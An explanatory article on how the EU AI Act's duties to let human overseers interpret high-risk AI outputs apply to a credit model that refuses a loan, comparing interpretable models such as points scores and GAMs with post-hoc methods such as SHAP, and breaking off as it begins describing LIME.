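# Explaining high-risk AI systems to human overseers, and exceptions to the duty to explain

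## What the law requires and why some models are hard to explain

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights, such as software that scores borrowers or sorts job applicants. One requirement is that the people overseeing such a system must be able to interpret its output. Some of these systems use models so complex that even their developers cannot explain a given output. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone can meet this requirement for such models, and about what should happen if nobody can.

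### A refused loan

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old woman who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her current account and applies for a bank loan. A model that uses her age, income and balance rejects her application. The bank tells her that her balance is too low and advises her to raise it to $14,000 and apply again.

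Suppose the bank bought the model from a software company, and a loan officer reviews its decisions before the bank issues them. The software company is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its professional work. The loan officer is the overseer, whose job is to monitor the system, interpret its outputs and override them when needed. The Act has no single word for this person and refers instead to natural persons to whom "human oversight is assigned". The applicant is the affected person. A bank that has a model developed for it and puts it into service under its own name is both a deployer and a provider, according to the definition that accompanies the annotated text of *Article 26*.

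The loan officer needs to know whether this refusal is a mistake, and the applicant wants grounds to contest it or a way to get approved next time. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* (Nannini, 2024), a review of the legal and technical literature, finds a recurring conflict between the applicant's wish and companies' interest in guarding their algorithms and data as trade secrets. Secrecy is the easier problem to solve, because a regulator can order a company to open its files. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), the regulation that amended the Act this summer, lets the EU's AI Office order companies to open their files on the systems it supervises and to explain those systems. Such an order achieves little if the company opens everything and still cannot say why the model refused this woman.

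### Why holding every number is not enough

It helps to begin with a model where the difficulty does not arise. Take a linear score with made-up weights:

score = 0.5 × age + 1 × income + 2 × balance

Income and balance are in thousands of dollars, and the bank lends to anyone who reaches 94 points. The applicant has 16 points for age, 50 for income and 8 for her balance, which makes 74. She is 20 points short, and each extra thousand in the account adds 2, so she needs a balance of $14,000. In Günther and colleagues' example, she plans to get a raise to $55,000, which would let her save $5,000 a year and reach that balance at age 34. She would then have 17 + 55 + 28 = 100 points, enough for the loan, and she or the loan officer can check this by hand. They can also object to the formula, for example by asking why a thousand dollars in the bank should count for twice as much as a thousand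 dollars of yearly income. A score like this is an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly.

Now put a small neural network in its place, with the same three inputs and a hundred "hidden units" between them and the result. Each unit computes a little linear score of its own from four numbers (a weight for each input and a constant). If the result is positive the unit passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. The network multiplies what each unit passes on by a further weight and adds it all up with one last constant:

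score = c + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₁₀₀h₁₀₀, where hⱼ = max(0, aⱼ × age + bⱼ × income + dⱼ × balance + eⱼ)

That makes 501 numbers, or parameters, compared with three weights and a threshold in the linear score. But the network is hard to explain mainly because the effect of another thousand dollars in the account on the score now differs from one applicant to the next. That effect is the sum of vⱼ × dⱼ over the units that are passing something on, and which units those are depends on age, income and balance together. The effect can also change as an applicant's balance grows, and can even turn negative, so that she could get the loan with $14,000 in the account but not with $16,000.

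This can happen with other common models too. Günther and colleagues draw the decision boundary of a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees. In their drawing, a person who goes further than advised in the same direction loses the approval again. They acknowledge that a bank would be unlikely to use such an odd function, but the applicant cannot assume this, and she could not tell from the advice whether the bank uses one.

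The software company's developers chose the shape of the network and the records of past loans it would learn from, but a training program set its 501 numbers. The numbers started at random. The program ran old applications through the network, measured how far its scores were from what the borrowers actually did, and adjusted every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the errors stopped falling. A linear score can get its weights in much the same way and still be readable, because each weight means something by itself. A developer of the network can print all 501 numbers, follow the arithmetic for this applicant exactly, and learn that unit 37 passed on 4.2. That complete record gives no reason for the refusal, because nothing in the training pushed unit 37 to stand for anything a loan officer would recognise, such as unsteady income.

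*Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) lists this mismatch between learned representations and human concepts as a source of opacity, along with layered architectures, non-linearity and the large number of input features. Pavlidis writes that once developers have fixed the design and the learning environment, the model determines its parameters and how it reaches an answer, which "sometimes baffles its developers". A model is usually called a black box when people cannot follow its path from input to output, even with full access to it.

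Large language models are an extreme case, with billions of parameters and ordinary text as input. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often "surprised and alarmed" to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that they are right to be concerned. He also thought that recent advances had made it possible to succeed in understanding them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) reported that the leading companies had set up entire divisions to understand their models and still admitted that they did not fully understand them. Both pieces concern the most powerful general-purpose models, and they show that a company can build a model without fully knowing how it works. A credit model with three or even thirty inputs is far smaller, so these admissions do not prove that nobody can explain a loan refusal.

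### Explaining, interpreting and what the words cover

Explainability is how far someone can tell a person why a model produced a given output. Interpretability is how far a person can understand the model's inner workings. A model can be explainable without being interpretable. For example, the bank's advice about the $14,000 is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. A bank can give one even if nobody understands how its model works. In that case, the explanation is post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces it after the model has produced its output.

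The US standards body NIST nearly reverses these definitions. In its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), explainability means that people can easily understand how a model operates, and interpretability means that they can use its output to make a meaningful decision. In a separate report, NIST (2021) drew on experimental psychology to argue that the two are distinct requirements.

This difference in vocabulary matters because the AI Act requires that overseers be able to "interpret" outputs. In NIST's sense, a loan officer can interpret a score if she knows what it means for her decision. She might know, for example, that about one in five applicants with this score default, and that this figure is less reliable for the self-employed. She can know this even if the model is a black box. But if interpreting a score means understanding how the model arrived at it, she cannot interpret a score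 from a black box. The Act's text does not settle which meaning applies, and much of the later disagreement stems from this ambiguity.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all applicants, while a local one gives the reasons for a single output. The linear score's formula provides both. For the network, an accurate explanation of one refusal may be wrong for the next applicant, and a summary of the whole model may misdescribe an individual case. Lawyers have disagreed about which kind of explanation the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, requires. As Nannini recounts, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi read it as giving people only a right to know that automated decision-making exists and how it works in general, while Selbst and Powles argue that it includes a right to an explanation of the decision.

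### What the Act gives to overseers

A system that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* notes for the leasing trade. According to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not affect the classification under the European Commission's draft guidelines, so a bank cannot avoid it by having a loan officer involved. The Act requires human oversight of such systems because they are high-risk.

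Under Article 13, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, the provider (the software company) must make the system's design "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to be able to interpret what it produces and make proper use of it. It must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may make it dangerous or less accurate, and the measures for human oversight, including any technical aids to interpreting outputs. Two further items, each required only "where applicable", come closest to explaining a particular refusal: the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and any information that enables deployers to interpret that output. A provider could argue that the first item does not apply to a black box because it has no such capacity. An authority could answer that the general requirement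 of sufficient transparency still applies.

Article 14, from the same European Commission edition, turns to the overseer. Its first paragraph requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the second gives the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the third, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider either builds them into the system, "when technically feasible", or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The fourth paragraph is the centre of the whole dispute. The provider must hand over the system in such a way that overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

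- understand its capacities and limitations properly and monitor it, so as to spot anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available";
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
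- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

(A fifth paragraph, on biometric identification, adds a check by two people.)

Only the third item is about interpretation, but the others depend on it. An overseer can press a stop button without an explanation, but a loan officer who is free to reverse a refusal has no basis for doing so if she cannot tell whether the refusal is sound. She could look at the applicant's file and form her own judgment. That may be good oversight, but she would be redoing the assessment rather than interpreting the model's output.

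Article 26, again in the European Commission's text, sets out the duties of the deployer, here the bank. The bank must follow the instructions for use, and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. It must also monitor the system, a duty that a financial institution satisfies by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. If the bank has reason to think that use according to the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. The article does not oblige the bank to find out how the model works, so the bank depends on what the provider hands over.

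### What the Act gives to affected persons

None of the provisions discussed so far gives the applicant an explanation, but Article 26 does give her notice. A deployer that uses a system listed in the Act's Annex III to make or assist decisions about people must tell them that it is using the system.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Exceptions in other laws can limit this right. An opinion piece for the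 research programme AlgoSoc also expresses doubt that the right will add much to the equivalent one in the GDPR.

This right is to an explanation of the decision, and it covers the model only as far as the model's role in that decision. Suppose the bank writes: "Our system scored your application below the threshold, mainly because of your balance, and a loan officer confirmed the refusal." That describes the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision, but not how the network combined its inputs. But the consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that what consumers learn under Article 86 must enable them to challenge AI decisions effectively. For the applicant to do so, "mainly because of your balance" has to be true of the model, and the bank can vouch for that only as far as the provider's information allows.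 In practice, her right therefore depends on Article 13, which gives her no direct rights.

### When the duties apply

Most of this does not bind anyone yet. The EU published the Digital Omnibus as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The regulation delays the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators said they delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

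Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone, so it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Its present effect is doubtful, because the right covers decisions based on high-risk systems and the amendment postponed the section that determines which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On a literal reading, an applicant whom a bank refuses in December 2026 may have a right to an explanation although no bank is yet obliged to give one.

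### How much the wording leaves open

"Sufficiently transparent" does not specify what level of understanding is required, and "as appropriate and proportionate" does not specify who judges or by what measure. The reference to "available" interpretation tools is also ambiguous. It may mean that a provider has done enough once it supplies the best tools that exist, however poor, or only that overseers should remember to use them. There is a case for such language, because one text has to govern a points table, a medical image reader and a language model, and a fixed technical test would suit at most one of them. But the software company therefore cannot tell in advance whether its network complies.

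Standards were supposed to fill the gap, since the Act presumes that a system that conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have now published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk and leave the requirements themselves to later guidelines. Pavlidis wrote in early 2024 that the exact techniques and requirements for explainability had still to be determined and tested in practice, and that remains true nearly three years later.

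So it is unsettled what the loan officer needs to know. On a lenient reading, she needs to know what the score means, how often it is wrong and when to distrust it. On a stricter reading, she needs to know why the model rejected this applicant, and the bank is not allowed to use the model if nobody can tell her. Nannini reports that Selbst and Powles took a similar view of the GDPR, arguing that nobody may lawfully deploy a system that cannot meet the law's demands.

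There are four main views on what to do about this. Some hold that high-stakes decisions should rest only on interpretable models, so that the overseer can see the reasons for an output in the model itself. Others think an overseer can do her job with a usable explanation of the output, without understanding the model's inner workings. A third group would either grant explainability waivers, which allow the use of a model that falls short of the standard under stated conditions, or set graded duties, which become stricter depending on the system's risk, autonomy or context. A fourth group expects little from individual overseers, whatever they are told, and relies on institutions to test, audit and supervise the system as a whole.

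## The case for using only models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would tell the bank to stop trying to explain its network and use a model the loan officer can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, gives this advice for any decision that deeply affects people's lives. Its examples come mostly from criminal justice, medicine and lending.

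### Why an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of what the black box does. If the second model matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. So as long as there is a reason to keep the black box, the explanation differs from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of loan applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and a loan officer cannot tell which group an applicant belongs to.

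Even an explanation that predicts a black box's outputs perfectly may give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it. If so, ProPublica mistook a pattern in the scores for the way COMPAS computes them. She would rather call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

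This argument works against using a simple model to stand in for a complex one, but not against every post-hoc explanation. When the bank tells the applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan, it can check this by running the changed application through the network. Rudin objects to such advice for a different reason, which is that several changes would usually have worked and the bank does not know which is easiest for the applicant.

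Rudin also makes two practical arguments that hold even if explanations are accurate. First, overseers often know things that the model does not take into account. COMPAS scores leave out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine the score with that information themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With an interpretable model, they could see the omission. Second, complicated models need a lot of data entry. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

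Rudin proposed two rules. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would let companies introduce black boxes if they reported how accurate interpretable models are at the same task. Even the stricter rule would permit a black box that outperforms every interpretable model, but Rudin expected this to happen rarely. She wrote that she had worked on many high-stakes applications and had not yet found one that needed a black box.

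### Trees, points and curves

A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, that leads to a prediction. A rule list is an especially simple tree. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences, and otherwise predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules alone are about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

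A points score adds and subtracts a few whole numbers. Doctors have long written such scores by hand, but an algorithm can now choose the items and the points. For both rule lists and points scores, the algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

error on past cases + λ × size of the model

where size is the number of rules or items, and λ is the price of each one. If the error is the share of past cases that the model gets wrong and λ is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The search is hard. With ten possible items and whole-number points from −10 to 10, there are about 17 trillion different scores. Much of the work of Rudin's group has gone into algorithms that find the best one without trying them all.

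A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(income) + f₃(balance)

The curves can have any shape. For example, f₃ could rise steeply up to $10,000 and then level off, because savings beyond that do little to predict whether someone will repay. A linear score is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line, and Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, class points scores as a kind of linear model. In this GAM, the effect of another thousand dollars depends only on the applicant's balance, whereas in the network from the loan example it also depended on her age and income. The bank can therefore print the curve, and the loan officer can look up the effect.

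Most of the comparisons below use a version called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) presented in *InterpretML*. It learns its curves with the same techniques many black boxes use, and adds terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as age and income.

### How much a person can follow

Interpretable models differ in how much of them a person can follow. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) sort them by three properties in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. A model is simulatable if a person can work through all of it and arrive at its output. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself, even when there are too many parts to work through. Algorithmic transparency is the least demanding property, requiring only that a person understands the procedure behind the outputs.

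Billa and colleagues classify decision trees as simulatable, and linear models and EBMs as decomposable. Their example of algorithmic transparency is the nearest-neighbours method, which compares an applicant with the most similar people in the records and bases its prediction on what happened to them. A loan officer can understand this procedure completely but may still be unable to say why it picked those people out of thousands.

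These labels only hold for models of a reasonable size. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to make sense of. By Rudin's standard, a model should fit on an index card or a sheet of paper.

The AI Act does not mention these levels. A loan officer needs a decomposable model to explain why the model refused an applicant, because she has to see what each input contributed, and a simulatable one to redo the decision herself.

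### Checking one refusal by hand

Suppose the bank replaces its network with the following score, which again uses made-up points. The same woman applies to borrow $20,000. She has an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account.

| Item | Points | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Balance below $5,000 | +2 | +2 |
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 | 0 |
| Loan is more than a third of yearly income | +1 | +1 |
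| Yearly income of $45,000 or more | −1 | −1 |
| Three years or more in current job | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 |

More points mean a higher risk of default, which the bank calculates as

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score))

The loan officer does not need the formula, because the bank can print the results on the same page: 4.7% for 0 points, 11.9% for 1, 26.9% for 2 and 50% for 3. The bank refuses anyone whose result is above 20%, so it refuses this applicant.

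The officer checks the five items against the file. The file lists the applicant as having been in her job for two years, but her employer's letter says four. Correcting this removes a point and lowers the risk to 11.9%, so the officer reverses the refusal. The officer might also notice that the score counts only the current account, while the applicant has $12,000 in savings at another bank, and can see that a balance of that size would have removed two points. This is what Rudin means when she says overseers need to combine a model with what they know from elsewhere.

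The officer can also see the score's faults. It treats $4,999 and $5,000 as completely different balances, which a GAM with a smooth curve would not do. But she cannot see whether two points is the right penalty for a low balance. To find out, someone has to compare the score's predictions with what past borrowers did, just as with a black box.

### Many models fit the same data about equally well

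Rudin's case for expecting a model this simple to predict well starts from the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that it undermines Breiman's own belief that accurate models usually had to be complex.

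Her argument begins with noise. Two applicants with identical files may fare differently because one of them loses her job, and no model given only the files can predict the difference. This limits how accurate any model can be. Noise also makes very flexible models do worse on new applicants, because they fit accidents in the old data. Many models therefore end up close to the limit. Most complex functions have simpler functions near them that give almost the same outputs. So if the set of models whose accuracy is within, say, half a percentage point of the best is large, it probably contains some of these simpler ones.

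Rudin's evidence from credit scoring goes back to Bruce Hoadley's reply to Breiman's paper. Hoadley designed scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, and found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed the same on test data. His scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and that an additive model built by a team that included her won one of the prizes.

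On this argument, a good interpretable model is likely but not guaranteed to exist, and someone would still have to find it. The argument also depends on noise in the data, so it is weak where the inputs determine the outcome.

The same argument implies that the applicant's decision, and the reason she gets for it, may depend on which of several equally accurate models the bank chose. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models of nearly identical accuracy gave contradictory explanations, with the same input counting in favour under one model and against under another. In other experiments, advice that would have reversed one model's decision failed on an equally good alternative. Interpretable models have the same problem. The reason the applicant gets is true of the score the bank chose, but there may well be another five-item score that is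 just as accurate and would have accepted her. Rudin regards this freedom to choose as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes the most sense to them. That is reasonable, but it does not help an applicant whom the other score would have accepted.

### What interpretability costs in accuracy

Most objections to Rudin's position are about accuracy. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, accuracy generally falls as interpretability rises. Rudin complained in her original paper that the US defence research agency DARPA had illustrated this claim with a graph that was not based on data. There is now plenty of data, at least for tables in which each row is a person or thing and each column is a meaningful quantity such as income.

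*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares six models on 24 real datasets from areas such as credit risk, marketing and health. It measures performance by AUC. In credit risk, for example, this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who defaults than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The paper also counts the separate parts of each model that a reviewer would have to inspect.

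| Model | Kind | Mean AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Black box (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | GAM with pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Black box (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Short rules | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | Short patterns | 0.900 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | Short patterns and pairs | 0.898 | 134 |

The EBM gives up almost nothing. The compact models lose about one point of AUC, which means that out of 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a non-defaulter, they put about 900 in the right order instead of 909. (The two IAIML models are Krishnamoorthy's own.)

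But the EBM has more parts than XGBoost. Krishnamoorthy warns that the parts are not equivalent, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the EBM, because its parts form curves that people can plot, whereas boosted trees spread the effect of one input over many trees. Still, no loan officer will read 2,278 table entries. The EBM is the only interpretable model here that matches the black boxes, and although it is decomposable, it would not fit on Rudin's index card. The interpretable models that come closer to fitting score a point lower.

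Larger comparisons that include newer black boxes show a bigger gap. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that met its criteria, several of them about credit. It ranked models by Elo rating, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means a model should win about ten times out of eleven. The EBM reached 1,292 at its best settings, compared with 1,569 for the leading neural network and 919 for linear models. The network should therefore beat the EBM on roughly five datasets out of six.

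Elo shows how often a model wins but not by how much. Erickson and colleagues also compared each model's error with that of the best method on each dataset. Averaged over all datasets, the best method's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 30.6% lower than that of linear models. It was also 6.4% lower than the leading network's, since no method wins everywhere. If the EBM has an AUC of 0.80 on some dataset, its error is 0.20. Cutting that error by 14.4% would raise the AUC to about 0.83, a difference that would matter to a bank.

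How much effort developers put in also matters. With default settings, the EBM scored 1,202 and LightGBM 1,206, practically a tie. LightGBM does better when developers tune it and combine several versions. A bank that would have used a black box with default settings therefore loses little by using an EBM instead.

The best black boxes have improved since then, largely because of tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that learn from many tables and can then make predictions on a new one with little or no further tuning. *Thinking in Depth* (October 2026) reports a ranking on the same 51 datasets in which the top tabular foundation model scored 1,883 and the best linear model scored 1,033. Progress has been quick. TabPFNv2 was the strongest model on small datasets in 2025, but it wins slightly less than half of its comparisons on a leaderboard in *TabAbax* (November 2026).

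These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's 2025 claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems "because they can't". But the 51 datasets are not all noisy. Some cover the strength of concrete or the sound made by aircraft wings, which the inputs largely determine, so a complex model has more to find. Loan defaults are much less predictable, and data on credit card defaults was among the hardest for all the models in Krishnamoorthy's comparison. The average over the 51 datasets therefore probably overstates how much accuracy a bank would lose by using a readable model. To measure its own loss, the bank would have to build both kinds of model on its own records, which is roughly what Rudin's weaker rule would require.

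It would also have to try more than one kind of interpretable model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, XGBoost scores 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression, a linear model, only 0.358, so testing logistic regression alone would greatly exaggerate how much performance is lost by using an interpretable model. On another, logistic regression scores 0.701, close to XGBoost's 0.716, while the tree scores 0.645. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as default, and no reliable way to tell from a dataset's features which method would perform best. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), one reason GAMs sometimes fall short is that they lose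 accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs in combination.

So the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy is too strong, even for tabular data. They usually lose little compared with ordinary boosted trees, and apparently more compared with the best recent networks. Whether a point of AUC matters depends partly on whose money is at stake. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) reports interviews with twenty finance professionals, who treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, and speed and cost as secondary. People with these priorities will not readily give up a point of AUC unless the law requires it. Yet Evite and colleagues also note that scorecards and decision trees remain common in regulated credit risk because they are easy to audit.

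Rudin also replies that people who can read a model can find problems in its data, a benefit that benchmarks cannot test because they hold the data fixed. She worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came when power engineers read the models, noticed things that made no sense, and helped her team correct the data. If that is typical, an interpretable model can end up more accurate than a black box that beats it on a benchmark. But this is one project, described by a participant, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

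### Why images, speech and text are different

None of these comparisons covers images, speech or ordinary text, where Rudin agrees that neural networks are far ahead. In a table, somebody has already chosen meaningful columns, but a single pixel means nothing, so a points score for pixels would be useless however short. An image model has to build its own features, such as edges, shapes and eventually faces, and people may have no names for them. Images also have less noise, because a photograph of a chair shows a chair every time, so making the model more complex keeps improving its accuracy.

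Rudin proposes changing image-classification networks so that people can follow their steps. Her group built networks that learn typical parts of each category during training, such as the head or throat of a particular kind of sparrow. The network compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes, adds up the similarities, and uses the total to choose a category. Since these comparisons are the actual computation, nobody has to work out afterwards how the network reached its result. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from.

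Networks that classify images by matching them to training examples are less readable than a points score. A radiologist using one could see that it had matched a shadow on a scan to a tumour in a training image. But the network learned its measure of similarity during training, and she could not see why it matched those two patches.

### Do people understand interpretable models better?

The argument so far depends on people being able to understand interpretable models. Bell and colleagues (2022) tested this in real policy settings. According to the summary in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), they found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than black boxes.

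Buying a points score does not by itself fulfil the bank's duty. The AI Act concerns whether overseers can interpret an output, and they may be unable to even when the model is readable in principle. A loan officer could misread a curve or lose track of a tree with sixty branches.

It is less of a problem for Rudin's main argument, which is about whether the reasons are true. If the loan officer misunderstands a points score, a colleague can show her the mistake, but if a wrong explanation led her to misunderstand a black box, the colleague has only the same explanation to go by. Still, a bank that adopts an interpretable model should test whether its loan officers can use it.

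### Systems built on language models

Now suppose the bank wants a large language model to read applicants' bank statements and letters and recommend a decision. Nobody can read such a model. Under Rudin's stricter rule, the bank could not use it if a points score predicted defaults equally well from the same information. If the letters contained something useful that no interpretable model could extract, the rule would allow the language model. A requirement to use only interpretable models, without exception, would still forbid it, and the bank would lose that useful information. Proposals for waivers would allow it under certain conditions.

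One compromise keeps much of what Rudin wants. The language model could fill in the five items of the points score, citing the page where it found each one, and the score would determine the decision. The loan officer could then check every item against the documents, but she would miss anything important that the language model had left out unless she read the documents herself. This works if the bank needs only a handful of facts. It would work less well for an employer who uses a language model to judge the quality of written applications, because it is hard to say in advance which facts to extract.

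Others want to build language models that are interpretable from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* bases a training method on the many-good-models argument. Ordinary training produces one of many equally good models, more or less by chance, and researchers then try to explain it. The paper instead proposes constraining training so that it can only produce models with the required structure, much as Rudin's group did for images. The result would at best be decomposable, since no loan officer could work through a large language model by hand. She would have to rely on the developers' account of what its parts mean, and somebody would have to check that account.

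## The case that a usable explanation is enough

A bank that keeps its neural network can still try to explain each output well enough for the reader to act on it. Supporters of this approach think the duty to explain is feasible because it depends on what the reader has to do, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer has to follow the network's arithmetic to act on its output.

Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Get Your Act Together*, connect this view to a difference in how computer scientists and lawyers see transparency. Computer scientists tend to treat it as a property of the model, whereas lawyers treat it as a means to something else, such as working out who is to blame for a wrong decision. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, likewise define an explanation as an answer to a question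 that helps its intended audience understand. They add that the law is often written with an average customer in mind, so a company need not write a different explanation for every person.

Whether this works depends on what the available methods can tell a reader. Three of them come up constantly in the legal debate.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

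A made-up model predicts the risk of default from income and debt. For a reference applicant with an ordinary income and little debt, it predicts a risk of 0.20. If only the income is low, the risk is 0.30, and if only the debt is high, it is 0.35. The woman who wants the loan has both a low income and high debt, and her risk is 0.65. The explanation has to divide the 0.45 difference between her risk and the reference applicant's among the two inputs.

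The method turns the reference applicant into the real one, changing one input at a time, and records how far the prediction moves. The order matters:

| Order | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | Income: 0.20 to 0.30, so +0.10 | Debt: 0.30 to 0.65, so +0.35 |
| Debt first | Debt: 0.20 to 0.35, so +0.15 | Income: 0.35 to 0.65, so +0.30 |

Neither order is more correct, so the method averages them. Income gets (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20 and debt gets (0.35 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.25. The shares always add up to the whole difference, and an input that never affects the prediction gets nothing.

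The general rule is

share of input i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S is the set of inputs that already have the applicant's values when i's turn comes, and v is the prediction at that point. With thirty inputs there are about a billion possible sets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. The common version of SHAP also compares the applicant with the average prediction across the data instead of with one reference person.

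A loan officer can use these shares much as she would use a points score. She sees that debt contributed 0.25, checks that entry in the file, and finds that it includes a loan the applicant has already repaid. She can then correct the entry and run the model again, which gives a risk of 0.30 if the corrected debt is at the ordinary level.

But the officer would be wrong to read the shares as forecasts. The debt's share of 0.25 suggests that removing the debt would lower the risk to 0.40, but the risk would fall to 0.30. Low income and high debt together add 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the averaging gives half of this extra to each. Suppose a second model predicts 0.20, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.65 for the same four cases. Its shares are also 0.20 and 0.25, but under that model removing the debt would lower the risk to 0.40. She cannot tell from the shares which model the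 bank uses.

This ambiguity disappears if each input has a separate effect, as in a generalised additive model without pairwise interactions. Günther and colleagues point out that a SHAP value then depends only on its own input and matches that input's curve. SHAP values are therefore easiest to interpret for models that people could read without them.

### LIME

LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, builds a simple model that only has to imitate the black box for cases close to one applicant. It works like this:

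1. Make many altered copies of the applicant's file.
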